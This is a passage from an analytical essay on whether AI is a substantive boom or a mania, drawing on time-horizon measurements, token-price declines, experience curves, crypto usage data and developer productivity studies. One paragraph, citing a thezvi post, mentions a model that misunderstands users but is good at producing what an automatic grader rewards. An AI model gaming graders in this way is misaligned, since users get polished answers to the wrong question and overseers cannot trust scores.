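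Naam calculates from such data that the 80% horizon on real tasks was about 16 minutes at OpenAI, after an adjustment in the agents' favour, and about 9 minutes at Google. Benchmark-based estimates are 33 and 41 times longer, respectively. Part of the gap arises because METR times people who come to each task without background, and a specialist who knows the project might be up to ten times faster. Even a tenfold difference would leave the benchmark-based estimates three or four times longer, probably because real work is messier.

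The two sides also disagree about how fast AI is improving. Naam finds that OpenAI's 80% horizon, the length of task its agents complete 80% of the time, grew much more slowly from June to October than forecasts based on METR's chart predicted. But OpenAI's agents completed 35% of four-to-eight-hour tasks in October, a higher rate than they achieved on tasks half as long in March. The length of task they could complete at a similar rate therefore more than doubled in seven months. Both findings can be true if the agents improved faster at long, difficult tasks than at completing short ones reliably.

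AI models perform worst at work that requires judgement. In METR's November tests, models had to design new AI evaluations, and METR's staff found none of the results useful. Models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. METR rated newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar" at designing evaluations, up from "clearly below the bar" a year earlier. Sayash Kapoor, a computer scientist and frequent critic of AI hype, told MIT Technology Review that the shortfall on open-ended tasks did not surprise him.

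This weakness resembles the brittleness of expert systems in that a wrong answer can look just like a right one. thezvi's *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* describes a model from November 2026 that solves extremely hard problems but often misunderstands what the user wanted, and is good at producing what an automatic grader will reward. Current models have far more general knowledge than XCON, so they can handle many exceptions that nobody wrote down. But a user who receives a polished answer to the wrong question still has to notice the mistake.

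## Is the cost of a given capability falling?

A developer can raise a test score by improving an AI system or by spending more each time it runs. To separate the two, an analyst has to compare the cost of reaching the same score in different years. In a substantive boom that cost usually falls as engineers improve the product and the way they make it. It need not fall in a mania, because buyers are paying for the chance to resell.

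A long fall in price is also hard to sustain unless costs fall too. A seller that charges less than a product costs to make loses more money as sales grow. Investors may cover such losses for a few years, but they are much less likely to cover them for decades, or for every competing seller at once.

### Wright's law and Moore's law

In 1936 Theodore Wright, an American aircraft engineer, reported that the labour needed to build an aeroplane fell by a steady percentage each time the total number built doubled. Economists call this pattern an experience curve, and its usual formula is Wright's law:

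> C(x) = C1 · x^(−b)

Here x is the number of units made so far, C1 is the cost of the first unit, and b sets how steeply the cost falls. Doubling x multiplies the unit cost by 2^(−b), so the learning rate, the percentage fall per doubling, is 1 − 2^(−b). If b is 0.322, then 2^(−b) is 0.80 and the learning rate is 20%. If the first unit costs $1,000, the second costs $800, the fourth $640 and the thousandth about $108.

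Moore's law began as a 1965 observation by Gordon Moore, later a founder of Intel, about the number of components on a chip. Researchers now also use the name for any cost that falls by a constant percentage each year:

> C(t) = C0 · e^(−rt)

In this version time replaces production, and r is the yearly rate of decline. As *Historical Costs of Coal-Fired Electricity and Implications for the Future* (2010) notes, the two laws are not necessarily incompatible. The systems theorist Devendra Sahal had shown why in 1979. If cumulative production grows exponentially at a rate g, then x = x0 · e^(gt), and Wright's law becomes:

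> C(t) = C1 · x0^(−b) · e^(−bgt)

This is Moore's law with r = bg. For example, with a learning rate of 20% and cumulative production growing by 40% a year, costs fall by about 10% a year. The data fit both laws equally well.

If production stalls, costs stop falling under Wright's law but keep falling on schedule under Moore's law. Anyone who expects AI to keep getting cheaper after an investment crash is therefore assuming something like Moore's law. The record so far can't confirm that assumption, because AI output has grown rapidly throughout the boom.

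### How far ahead the curves can forecast

In 2013 Béla Nagy and colleagues tested several such formulas on 62 technologies. They fitted each formula to the early part of a technology's history and compared its forecast for the later part with what happened. Wright's law gave the best forecasts, with Moore's law close behind, according to their abstract, which *Technological Parasitism* (2019) quotes. The square root of the error, measured on a logarithmic scale, grew linearly with the forecasting horizon, at about 2.5% a year. Doubling the horizon therefore roughly quadruples the error.

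Farmer and Lafond (2015), in *How predictable is technological progress?*, applied a version of Moore's law to 53 technologies. In their model, the logarithm of cost changes each year by a constant amount plus a random shock. If the shocks are independent, which is a simplification of their model, the variance of the forecast error is roughly:

> K² × (τ + τ² ÷ n)

K is the typical size of a yearly shock, τ is the number of years ahead, and n is the number of yearly changes used to estimate the trend. The first term in the brackets comes from future shocks and the second from error in the estimated trend. For a forecast ten years ahead, the sum in the brackets is about 13 with 30 years of data but 43 with only three years, which makes the typical error 1.8 times as large. Good price data for language models go back only about three years, so extrapolating them for a decade is risky even if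 nothing about the industry changes.

*How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (2017) compared the errors of the two laws. In the vast majority of cases they erred in the same direction and by a similar amount, and Wright's law was only slightly more accurate, as expected from Sahal's argument.

Computing has the most impressive record. In a 2007 study, the economist William Nordhaus found that its performance had improved by a factor of between 1.7 trillion and 76 trillion since clerks did sums by hand, depending on the measure. The improvement sped up sharply around the Second World War. Computing also kept getting cheaper throughout the dot-com crash. A steady fall in cost is good evidence that a technology is real, but it is little help in judging whether shares in it are worth their price.

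### Solar panels, nuclear reactors and Bitcoin

Solar panels are the standard success story. Adjusted for inflation, they cost around $100 per watt of capacity in the mid-1970s and under $0.40 by 2019. The cost fell by roughly 20% with each doubling of cumulative production. The first customers put panels on satellites and at remote sites, where other power was even more expensive. Governments in Japan, Germany and elsewhere later subsidised ordinary buyers, and the extra production helped bring costs down further.

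Even solar prices were a poor guide over short periods. In the mid-2000s a shortage of purified silicon kept panel prices up while manufacturing was improving. Prices fell steeply once new silicon plants opened, and in later gluts some manufacturers sold panels below cost. An analyst who looked at only three years could have badly misjudged the trend in either direction, but no shortage or glut could account for the fall over four decades.

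Nuclear plants, by contrast, became more expensive to build in the United States. In 1954 Lewis Strauss, chairman of the US Atomic Energy Commission, looked forward to electricity "too cheap to meter". But a kilowatt of capacity cost several times as much to build, after inflation, in American plants finished in the late 1980s as in those begun in the mid-1960s. Regulators tightened safety rules while plants were under construction, utilities ordered many different designs, and delays added interest. Costs also rose in France, but much less. South Korea repeatedly built similar reactors and reported falling costs.

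A technology can be useful even if its costs rise, as reactors were for producing electricity, but it will probably spread much less than its promoters expect. Nuclear power also shows that builders don't automatically learn by doing, because they learn less when each project differs from the last.

Bitcoin has a rule that prevents the cost of mining from falling with experience. Miners are computers that compete to add the next block of transactions to the shared record by guessing numbers until one computer finds a number that meets a condition. The winner receives new coins, 3.125 per block since April 2024. About every two weeks, the software adjusts the difficulty of the guessing so that a new block appears every ten minutes on average, however many machines take part.

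Miners therefore earn about 450 new coins a day in total, worth about $57 million at Bitcoin's peak price and about $25 million at its low in November 2026. When the price rises, running more machines becomes profitable, so the difficulty goes up and each coin takes more guesses. The difficulty drops again if the price falls and some miners switch off. Chips have become far better at guessing, but all miners buy the better chips, so the difficulty rises and cancels out the gain.

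The cost of mining a coin follows its price, whereas in most industries cheaper production lowers the price. Supporters say the expense is worthwhile because it makes the record expensive to falsify. They may be right, but growth in mining mainly reflects a high price, so an analyst who already knows the price learns little more from it.

### From $20 to $0.07 per million tokens

AI companies charge developers by the token, which is usually a few letters or a short word. The price of output at the level of GPT-3.5, the model behind the first version of ChatGPT, fell from $20 per million tokens in November 2022 to $0.07 in October 2024. PYMNTS's *AI Labs Stop Competing on Smarts and Start Competing on Price* cites these figures from Stanford University's AI Index. A model is at this level if it scores at least 64.8% on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge.

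Epoch AI's price table gives the exact dates. GPT-3.5 came out on 30 November 2022, and Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash-8B, which scored 75% at $0.07, on 3 October 2024. The interval is 673 days, or 1.843 years, so the yearly factor is:

> (20 ÷ 0.07)^(1 ÷ 1.843) ≈ 21.5

R&D World gives the interval as 18 months, which would double the rate to about 43-fold a year. The rate depends even more on the starting date. In March 2023, 96 days after the start of the series, OpenAI released GPT-3.5 Turbo at $2, a tenfold cut. From then until October 2024, the price fell about 8-fold a year. One company's early price cut therefore accounts for much of the headline rate.

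Other milestones give very different results. Epoch AI measured how quickly the price of reaching various scores fell on six benchmarks, and found rates from 9-fold to 900-fold a year. The top figure is based on only four models, released over seven months of 2024, with prices that fell from $7.50 to $0.12. A trend line through them, extended to a full year, gives nearly 900-fold. Epoch AI warned that the fastest declines were recent and might not last.

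### Why the estimates disagree

*The Price of Progress* (Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues, 2025) measured the cost of running a whole benchmark, which is the price per token multiplied by the number of tokens the model uses. Newer "reasoning" models write out long intermediate steps before they answer, so they can be expensive per question even when their price per token is low. Among models that offered the best value when they appeared, the cost of achieving a given score fell about 5- to 10-fold a year between April 2024 and November 2025. The estimated annual fall was 5.3-fold on GPQA Diamond, a set of PhD-level science questions, and 11.7-fold on competition mathematics. The estimate for SWE-bench Verified, the programming test, used only 13 data points, too few to rule out the possibility that the cost had not fallen at all.

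In September 2026 Epoch AI published an estimate by Luke Emberson and David Roodman that also counts the tokens used. They tracked the cheapest model able to reach each score on five benchmarks. Pplware's *Nem a eletricidade, nem as baterias* reports that the cost of reaching a given score had fallen by 47% a quarter since 2023, or 13-fold a year. In January 2025 OpenAI's o3 answered 81% of GPQA Diamond questions correctly at about $0.30 a question. Less than 18 months later, GPT-5.6 Luna did as well at $0.0004 a question.

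Zhu (2026), in *The Price of Intelligence*, got a far lower figure by tracking the prices of all the models on sale. Zhu estimated each model's capability from its benchmark scores, then used a regression to find how the price of a given capability changed from month to month. Economists call this a hedonic index, and statistical agencies have long used the method for computers. By this measure, the price per token fell by about 40% a year, or 1.7-fold, between January 2025 and July 2026.

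| Estimate | What it follows | Period | Yearly fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, 2025 | Token price of the cheapest model reaching a score | 2021 to early 2025 | 9- to 900-fold |
| Gundlach and colleagues | Cost of running a benchmark at a given score, best-value models | April 2024 to November 2025 | About 5- to 10-fold |
| Epoch AI, 2026 | Cost per question of the cheapest model reaching a score | 2023 to 2026 | 13-fold |
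| Zhu, hedonic index | Average list price per token at a given capability | January 2025 to July 2026 | 1.7-fold |
| Zhu, same models only | List prices of models already on sale | January 2025 to July 2026 | 1.07-fold |

The last two rows differ because companies rarely cut the price of an existing model and instead release a better one at a similar price. Half of the total fall came in February and September 2025, when new models such as DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-5 nano entered Zhu's data.

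The gap between 1.7-fold and 13-fold arises partly because the two estimates track different prices. Epoch AI follows the cheapest adequate model, as if customers always switched to it, while Zhu's index gives every listing equal weight, including expensive ones that few people use. Zhu could weight prices by actual use for only 56 models in 2025, all from a single marketplace. Their quality-adjusted price fell 7-fold a year unweighted and 21-fold when weighted, but that marketplace's users may switch unusually often.

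The rate of decline also depends on how old the milestone is. According to Pplware, Epoch AI found that the cost of reaching a given score fell by an average of 66% a quarter just after a model first reached it, but by only 32% a quarter two years later. These rates are equal to 75-fold and 4.7-fold declines a year, so a study of new milestones will show much faster declines than a study of old ones.

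Even so, these differences may not explain the whole gap. Zhu also used a method closer to Epoch AI's, tracking the cheapest token price among models in roughly the top quarter of capability as of January 2025. That price fell only 2.3-fold a year. The overall index did not fall between January and July 2026, although seven months is too short to establish a slowdown.

The results also depend on which benchmarks are used. Six of the ten that Zhu used to link older and newer models showed signs of possible contamination. Leaving those six out hardly changed the ranking of models, but a price index also depends on how much better one model is than another. Without them, the estimated fall in price shrank from 1.7-fold to 1.4-fold a year, and from 2.4-fold to 1.5-fold in another version of the calculation.

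*Tiered Super-Moore's Law* (Du, 2026) found rates close to Zhu's using a different method. Token prices halved every 1.10 years for cheap models and every 1.55 years for mid-priced ones, falling by factors of 1.9 and 1.6 a year. Du grouped models by price tier rather than capability, and the models in each tier also improved over time.

In all these studies, the price of a given capability is falling. Gundlach and colleagues' range of 5 to 10 times a year is a reasonable planning figure for a customer who switches to cheaper models, but a customer who stays with the same model saves almost nothing.

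### Comparison with older technologies

Pplware lists Epoch AI's figures for how fast the prices of other technologies fell. US household electricity became 1.05 times cheaper a year from 1892 to 1973, lithium-ion batteries 1.16 times from 1991 to 2024, computing 1.51 times from 1940 to 2001, and DNA sequencing 1.84 times from 2001 to 2025. On a logarithmic scale, AI's 13-fold yearly rate is about four times that of DNA sequencing and six times that of computing.

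The comparison favors AI because it sets three years at the start of a boom against averages over decades. DNA sequencing also had a burst of rapid cost decline, after a new kind of machine came in. The cost of sequencing a human genome fell about 5.5-fold a year, from about $7 million in late 2007 to under $8,000 in late 2011. AI's decline is still faster than that, but by a much smaller margin. Tom's Hardware's *The price of AI is crashing* adds that the electricity series stops before the recent growth of solar power.

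### Better algorithms, better chips and thinner margins

The price of AI can fall because chips improve, because models need less computing for the same result, or because sellers accept lower margins. Gundlach and colleagues tried to separate these causes using open-weight models, whose developers publish the trained model so that any company can run it. Hosting companies compete to sell the same model, so they can't charge much more than it costs to run.

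The cost of reaching a given score on GPQA Diamond with the best-value open-weight models fell 4.6-fold a year. Falling hardware costs, at about 30% a year, account for a factor of 1.43 (1 ÷ 0.7). The remaining factor is about 3.2, and it is nearly the same for competition mathematics. Gundlach and colleagues attribute this threefold yearly gain to algorithmic efficiency in a broad sense, including better training data, small models trained to imitate large ones, and designs that run only part of the network for each token.

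The remaining factor is competition. Dividing the fall in price for all best-value models by the fall for open-weight ones gives 1.2 on GPQA Diamond and 2.5 on competition mathematics. Shrinking margins therefore probably explain some of the decline, but much less than technical progress does.

This estimate depends heavily on selecting models that were unusually good value. Across all open-weight models with GPQA Diamond results, the cost of a given score fell only 1.2-fold a year, less than improvements in hardware alone would explain. Gundlach and colleagues suggest that many developers were aiming at something else, such as speed or other skills. They also describe an energy study's 3.1-fold gain as similar to their own gain of threefold a year, but the energy study's gain took two years, from 2023 to 2025, which is about 1.8-fold a year.

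Estimates for training are similar. Anson Ho and colleagues estimated in 2024 that the computing needed to train a language model to a fixed standard had halved about every eight months, a 2.8-fold reduction each year. Their 95% interval was 5 to 14 months, which corresponds to yearly reductions of 5.3-fold to 1.8-fold. Algorithmic progress is also much older than the current boom. In 2013 Katja Grace examined six areas of computing, including chess and factoring, and found that the gains from better algorithms were roughly 50% to 100% as large as those from better hardware.

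It is hard to fit an experience curve to AI because companies do not publish how many tokens they have produced in total, and because the savings come mostly from research and new models rather than from practice at running old ones. If research spending drives the decline in cost, a crash that cut research budgets would slow that decline, though existing models would stay as cheap as they were and hardware would probably keep improving.

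### Prices below cost

A low price may mean only that the seller is losing money. Hindustan Times' *AI gets cheaper, but human thought remains priceless* also repeats a caution from Epoch AI's report that the first company to reach a new capability can charge a premium until rivals catch up, so part of the rapid early fall in price may be the loss of that premium. Epoch AI did not test this explanation, but if it is right, the cost of producing the capability has fallen more slowly than its price.

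Subsidies are the opposite problem, because a price held below cost has to rise eventually. But they cannot explain most of the fall since 2022. If GPT-3.5-level output still cost $20 per million tokens to produce, a company selling a trillion tokens a day at $0.07 per million would lose about $20 million a day, or $7.3 billion a year. Independent hosts of open-weight models also have no obvious reason to accept such losses. Subsidies could more plausibly hold prices at a half or a third of cost, and checking that requires data on developers' margins after computing costs.

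Prices can also collapse because an industry has built too much, as telecom firms did with optical fibre. There is little sign of this in AI so far. In November 2026, Epoch AI's *Our latest work* described demand for AI chips as still exceeding supply. If companies with idle data centres later had to sell computing time at any price they could get, the falling prices would look like rapid technical progress. An analyst could tell the difference by checking whether the amount of computing per answer had also fallen.

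### The cost of a finished task

Customers want finished work, and the price of a token is only one part of what that costs:

> cost per finished task = (tokens used × price per token + cost of checking) ÷ success rate

In a hypothetical example, an old model uses 10,000 tokens per attempt at $10 per million, so each attempt costs $0.10. A new reasoning model costs half as much per token but uses 200,000 tokens, so each attempt costs $1, ten times as much. If checking each attempt takes $5 of a person's working time, and the success rate rises from 50% to 80%, the average cost per finished task, including failed attempts, still falls from $10.20 to $7.50.

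Zhu tried to build an index of this kind but could not tell whether the quality-adjusted price per task was rising or falling. The token counts came from a single measurement in July or August 2026, which Zhu had to apply to every earlier month, and the data included few of the cheapest models. Zhu withdrew a per-task result reported in an earlier version of the paper. Epoch AI's 13-fold figure covers more of the cheapest models, but its tasks are benchmark questions with known answers, so checking a model's work costs almost nothing.

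Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, estimated that leading models complete tasks at their 50% time horizon for about 3% of what a person would cost, and that this share has not risen as the models improved. The cost per task has gone up because the tasks are longer. At a 50% success rate, a customer pays for two attempts per success on average, which raises the share to about 6% before the cost of checking. For a task that takes a person ten hours, spending an hour checking each attempt would cost more than the AI does.

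### Old capabilities and new ones

The best available performance became more expensive even as old capabilities became cheaper. Gundlach and colleagues found that the cost of running the top-scoring model on a benchmark rose 3- to 18-fold a year. The two trends are compatible. If computing becomes ten times cheaper but a slightly better score takes a hundred times as much of it, the new record costs ten times as much as the old one.

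On GPQA Diamond, roughly half of the progress among best-value models disappeared when Gundlach and colleagues held the cost of running the benchmark constant. The effect was much smaller in mathematics and programming, perhaps because extra training had improved those skills without making the models more expensive to run. The cost of training the leading language models has also risen about 3.5-fold a year since 2020, according to an Epoch AI estimate that Hindustan Times cites.

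Falling prices are therefore much better evidence for the technology claim than for the AGI claim. A 280-fold fall in the price of GPT-3.5-level output made many applications affordable, but it didn't make the output any better. Forecasting AGI requires estimating the cost of things no system can do yet, and there is no price series for those.

Cheap computing still helps developers reach new capabilities, because they can run more experiments and let a model work longer on each problem. The philosopher Toby Ord had argued that the cost of running models could hold back progress. In a reply, Epoch AI agreed that reinforcement learning makes new tasks possible largely by teaching models to use longer outputs productively, but added that harder tasks often need more steps anyway. If so, some of the savings on each token will go toward using more tokens, and the most advanced work could remain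 expensive even as work that was advanced a year earlier becomes nearly free.

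## Is it used for more than speculation? Cryptocurrency and AI

As a technology gets cheaper, more people can afford to try it, but the number of users alone doesn't show whether they want the technology or a quick profit. One test is to subtract from all recorded activity whatever people do only because they expect an asset's price to rise. An analyst can then check how often people come back for the remaining uses and what they gain from them. In a substantive boom, the remaining activity should be large and keep growing even when prices fall, while in a mania there is little of it.

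Speculation can look a lot like use. If someone opens an account, buys a coin on Monday and sells it on Friday, the exchange records two transactions and counts her as an active customer.

### What remains of Bitcoin's volume

Bitcoin is convenient to study because its blockchain, the shared record of transactions, is public. In *Blockchain Analysis of the Bitcoin Market*, Makarov and Schoar (2021) linked blockchain addresses to 1,043 known entities, including 393 exchanges. They concluded that 90% of the recorded volume had no economic meaning because the coins had not changed owners.

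Part of this volume comes from the way Bitcoin works. A payer has to spend each amount she received in full, a bit like a banknote. If she has received 5, 7 and 10 bitcoins and owes 8, she can send the 10 and return the change of 2 to an address of her own. The blockchain records a movement of 10 bitcoins, although only 8 changed hands. Other owners pass their coins through long chains of temporary addresses, often to hide where the coins came from. A payment that goes through nine such addresses appears as ten transfers.

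Most of the remaining 10% was connected with trading. About 40% of that 10% went to known exchanges, 20% went to probable exchanges and trading desks, and another 20% went from these businesses to owners whom Makarov and Schoar could not identify. Everything else made up about 2% of the recorded volume. Illegal sales, scams and gambling together made up less than 3% of the real volume, so crime does not explain the demand for Bitcoin either.

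Not all exchange traffic is speculation. A person who wants to pay a foreign supplier in bitcoins usually has to buy them on an exchange first, and some people use exchanges to move savings out of countries that restrict transfers abroad. But a lot of speculation doesn't appear on the blockchain, because an exchange can record most trades between its customers in its own accounts.

Exchanges have often inflated those internal figures. In wash trading, the same party buys and sells an asset to create the appearance of activity. In *Crypto Wash Trading*, Cong and colleagues (2021) checked the sizes of trades for two patterns that fake trades generated by a computer often lack. One is Benford's law, under which the first digit in many natural sets of numbers is 1 about 30% of the time and 9 less than 5% of the time. The other is people's tendency to trade in round amounts. On average, over 70%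 of the volume that unregulated exchanges reported appeared to be fake.

*Detecting and Quantifying Wash Trading on Decentralized Cryptocurrency Exchanges* (2021) points out that Cong and colleagues relied on statistical patterns and had no records of individual accounts. The exchanges probably faked much of the volume themselves to climb the rankings, but individual traders can also fake trades.

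### Holding, paying and reselling

Household surveys avoid the problem of fake trades. *Banking* (2026), part of the Federal Reserve's annual survey of households, gives the share of American adults who used cryptocurrency for each purpose in the previous year.

| Use | 2021 | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bought it or held it as an investment | 11% | 8% | 7% | 7% | 9% |
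| Bought something or made a payment with it | 2% | 2% | 1% | 2% | 2% |
| Sent it to friends or family | 1% | 2% | 1% | 1% | 1% |

The share of people who invested in cryptocurrency fell after the crash of 2022 and later recovered, while the share who paid with it stayed at 1% or 2%. If people found it useful as money, the number paying with it should have grown over five years. Few of those who pay with it seem to do so regularly. In a separate survey that the Federal Reserve cites, 0.3% of adults had made a payment with cryptocurrency in the past month, compared with 67% for debit cards.

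Some people do benefit from using cryptocurrency for transactions. Among adults without a bank account, 6% used it this way, compared with 2% of other adults. Users' most common main reason was that the recipient preferred it (26%), while 19% chose it mainly for speed and 14% because it was cheaper. But fraud other than credit-card fraud affected 8% of adults, and 9% of those cases involved cryptocurrency. That is roughly 0.7% of adults, or about one victim of cryptocurrency-related fraud for every three people who used cryptocurrency for a transaction.

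El Salvador's government tried to create the missing demand. In September 2021 it made Bitcoin legal tender and offered $30 worth to citizens who downloaded its payment app. The economists Fernando Alvarez, David Argente and Diana Van Patten later surveyed 1,800 households and found that most people who had downloaded the app stopped using it after they spent the bonus, so the number of downloads overstated lasting use.

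When people buy an asset almost only to resell it, trading can collapse quickly, as it did with non-fungible tokens (NFTs) in 2022. An NFT is a blockchain entry that names the owner of a particular item, usually a digital picture. Monthly trading fell by about 97%, from $17 billion in January to under $0.5 billion in September, according to the data site Dune Analytics. Traders selling to themselves, known as wash trading, had inflated the January total, so genuine trade fell by less.

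An asset can still be useful when trade in it falls. House sales drop in a slump, but people go on living in the houses. NFTs had much less use apart from resale, because anyone could look at the same picture for free. Some tokens gave access to clubs or events, and a few buyers simply liked owning them.

### The case for stablecoins

Supporters of cryptocurrency have a better example in stablecoins, which are tokens that the issuer promises to exchange for a fixed amount of ordinary money, usually one dollar. People don't generally buy them hoping the price will rise. More than $300 billion worth were in circulation by late 2025.

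Much stablecoin use still depends on speculation, because traders keep money in stablecoins between bets on other coins. The consulting firm McKinsey and the data company Artemis estimated that only about $390 billion of the roughly $35 trillion in stablecoin transfers recorded in 2025 were real payments. That is just over 1% of the total, but roughly double the amount of real payments the year before. More than half were payments between businesses.

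Ordinary users could gain most by using cryptocurrency for remittances, the money that migrants send home. According to the World Bank, sending $200 abroad costs about $13 on average, or 6.5%. Transferring a stablecoin can cost less than a dollar, but the sender has to buy the coin and the recipient usually has to change it into local cash, so the saving depends on what they pay at each end. This use is still rare in the United States. In 2025, 1% of adults sent cryptocurrency to friends or family, and a third of those, or about 0.3% of all adults, sent some abroad.

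Stablecoins are therefore used for more than speculation, on a small but growing scale. This use only weakly supports the price of Bitcoin, since a business that pays a supplier in digital dollars does not need to own Bitcoin.

### How many people and companies use AI

ChatGPT users cannot resell their conversations at a profit, so the number of people using AI includes few direct speculators. Some companies, however, may adopt AI mainly to impress investors. User counts also include people who use AI only because it is free or because their employer requires it.

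OpenAI says that ChatGPT had 100 million weekly users in November 2023 and 1.2 billion in September 2026. These totals count someone who asks one question a week the same as someone who uses ChatGPT all day. A 2025 paper by OpenAI staff and outside economists found that about 700 million users sent 18 billion messages a week in July 2025, or 26 each on average, and that over 70% of the messages were unrelated to work. People were clearly coming back, though a few heavy users may have raised the average.

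The main American source on companies' use of AI is the Census Bureau's Business Trends and Outlook Survey. Until November 2025 the bureau asked each firm whether it used AI in "producing goods or services", and then it began asking about "any of its business functions" (Federal Reserve, 2026). A bakery that used a chatbot to write job advertisements could truthfully answer no to the old question and yes to the new one.

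The reported share was around 9% in mid-2025 and about 18% soon after the change. Poleg's *Firms using AI* marks this as a break in the series and warns against reading the jump as growth in adoption. Adoption was already growing before the change, and Allen's *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy* (2026) reports that the share rose by 68% in the year to September 2025. With the new wording, the share rose from 18% in November 2025 to 22% in July 2026, much more slowly than a comparison across the break would suggest.

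The figure also gives a firm with five employees the same weight as one with 50,000. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (2026) finds that 18% of firms used AI between November 2025 and January 2026, and that those firms employed 32% of workers. In a separate survey of individuals that Allen cites, about 41% said in November 2025 that they used generative AI for work. Some of them probably used it without the knowledge of their employer, or at least of whoever filled in the Census form.

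Any use of AI counts under both the old and the new Census questions, so a firm can answer yes if a single employee drafts emails with it. Use by 22% of firms is good evidence that AI has spread well beyond its own industry, but it is little help in judging how much those firms gain.

### What software developers gain

The best evidence on benefits comes from programming, partly because computers record each stage of the work. In early 2025 METR, the research group that measures AI time horizons, ran a randomised trial with 16 experienced open-source developers. The developers listed 246 tasks from their own projects, and METR randomly chose which ones they could use AI on. They expected AI to cut their time by about a quarter, but they took 19% longer with it (95% confidence interval 2% to 39%). Afterwards they still believed that AI had made them faster, which is a good reason to distrust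 surveys of how productive people feel.

METR (2026) repeated the experiment from August 2025 with newer tools and 57 developers. The ten returning developers finished an estimated 18% faster with AI, with an interval from 38% faster to 9% slower. The 47 new recruits finished an estimated 4% faster, with an interval from 15% faster to 9% slower, so both results are consistent with AI having no effect.

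METR considers the new data unreliable because developers increasingly refused to work without AI. Some stayed out of the study, and 30% to 50% of participants held back tasks they did not want to do by hand. One said he avoided submitting work that would take him 20 hours alone and two with AI. The experiment therefore missed the tasks with the largest gains, and the true speed-up was probably greater. METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which may have put some people off.

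Estimates from people's own use of AI, by contrast, tend to be too high. In *Exploratory transcript analysis for estimating time savings from coding agents* (2026), METR used the work records of seven of its technical staff and estimated that tasks they did with an AI coding agent would have taken 1.5 to 13 times as long without it. METR treats this as a rough upper limit on their productivity gain.

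Time savings can overstate how much value AI adds. Suppose a researcher spends one hour with AI on a chart that would have taken her ten hours alone. She works ten times as fast, but without AI she would never have made the chart, and it is worth only as much to her as two hours of her normal work. Subtracting the hour she spent leaves a gain of one hour. METR (2026) asked 349 technical workers how much more value they produced with AI, not how much faster they worked. Their answers ranged from about 1.4 to 2 times as much, according to O'Reilly's *Coding Was Never a Bottleneck*. But these are self-reports, like those that proved wrong in the first trial.

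*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) instead uses records from a whole software company, whose chief technology officer set a goal in June 2025 of doubling the number of pull requests per engineer within a year. A pull request is a set of changes that a developer submits for colleagues to check before it joins the main code. The study followed 802 developers from January 2024 to April 2026, during which the monthly number of pull requests per active developer more than doubled, from 21.2 to 44.3.

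That increase includes the effects of everything else that changed at the company. He and colleagues compared each developer's output before and after starting to use AI, and removed general trends by comparing them with coworkers whose AI use had not changed in the same month. Their main estimate is a 1.46-fold increase at the level of use reached by April 2026. Output rose by only about 12% when a developer first adopted AI, and most of the gain came later, with continued use. Two other methods put the average gain at 14% and 18%, neither statistically significant at the 5% level. He and colleagues think these methods underestimate an effect that grows over time.

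The company had announced its target publicly, so developers could have met it by splitting their work into smaller pieces. They mostly did not seem to, since the median pull request grew from 35 to 61 lines. Developers were active on about one more day a month, but the extra days explain at most a fifth of the gain. The improvement was much larger in newer code (44%) than in code begun before 2022 (12%, not statistically significant). The company also paid for unlimited AI use and wanted its staff to experiment, so an ordinary employer would probably see a smaller gain.

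### Why more code means only a little more software

*Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) follows the extra work further towards the customer. It covers over 100,000 developers on GitHub, a website where programmers store and share code, and matches each one with a similar developer from a year earlier. The table shows developers' activity after they had adopted all three generations of AI tools, from autocomplete to agents that work alone, as a multiple of their activity without the tools.

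| Stage of production | Multiple |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 |
| Files changed | 3.9 |
| Commits (saved sets of changes) | 2.8 |
| Pull requests | 2.5 |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 |
| Releases (versions ready for users) | 1.3 |

The gain shrinks at every stage. Commits rose by 180%, but releases rose by only 30%. The number of new apps increased in most of the four app marketplaces that Demirer and colleagues checked, but total use of new apps in their first three months did not rise in any of them. Many of the extra apps may have been poor, or people may need more time to find the good ones.

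Their explanation is that AI has sped up some stages of production while people still do the others at the old pace. The strength of this effect depends on the elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily more of one input can make up for a shortage of another. At zero, the inputs are useful only in fixed proportions, like left and right shoes. Demirer and colleagues estimate 0.25, which is close to that. For one stage at which code and human effort matter equally (an assumption made here to keep the arithmetic simple), their type of model gives:

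> output = (½ · A^(−3) + ½ · H^(−3))^(−1/3)

A is the amount of code, H is the human effort spent checking and finishing it, and both start at 1. The exponent comes from the elasticity, since (0.25 − 1) ÷ 0.25 = −3. If the amount of code doubles and human effort stays the same, output rises by 21%. With ten times as much code, it rises by 26%, and even unlimited code would add almost nothing more.

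Review was the bottleneck at the company that He and colleagues studied. The number of pull requests more than tripled, but the number of human reviewers grew only 1.5-fold, so each had about twice as many to check. The share of pull requests that received any human review fell from 89% to 68%, and the share with a written human comment fell from about 39% to 21%. Automatic reviewers took over much of the work. The share of changes that developers later had to undo did not rise, which is reassuring, but badly designed code can take years to cause trouble.

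O'Reilly describes a similar pattern in data from CircleCI, a company that runs automated tests on code. Testing activity rose by 59%, but the median team added 7% fewer changes to its main code.

The extra code may still be valuable. Demirer and colleagues could not observe software that companies write for themselves, which may provide much of the benefit. In McKinsey's 2026 survey, 32% of respondents said their organisation had decided against buying at least one software product or feature because it could build its own with AI agents.

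### What companies gain

*The state of AI in 2026* (Tinkoff, Van der Veken and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 1,719 people in May and June 2026. Almost nine in ten said their organisation regularly used AI, and 80% said AI had improved their own productivity. Only 37% attributed any of their organisation's earnings before interest and taxes to AI. About 6% qualified as "high performers", meaning they attributed at least 5% of those earnings to AI and called its effect significant.

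Singla, Sukharevsky and colleagues (2025) had reported 39% the year before. The margin of error on the change is about three points for samples of this size, so McKinsey is right to call the share flat. That is disappointing, because the proportion of AI-using organisations that had expanded their use of AI across the business rose from 38% to 44% over the same year.

A respondent may not know whether AI affected company earnings, especially if the savings are spread over many departments. The question also counts a 0.1% gain the same as a 4% gain, so the average benefit could have grown while the share of respondents reporting one stayed the same. More people reported gains in particular departments. For example, about 41% of those whose companies used AI in supply chain management said it had lowered costs there. Since they were describing their own employers' projects, they may have overstated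 the benefits.

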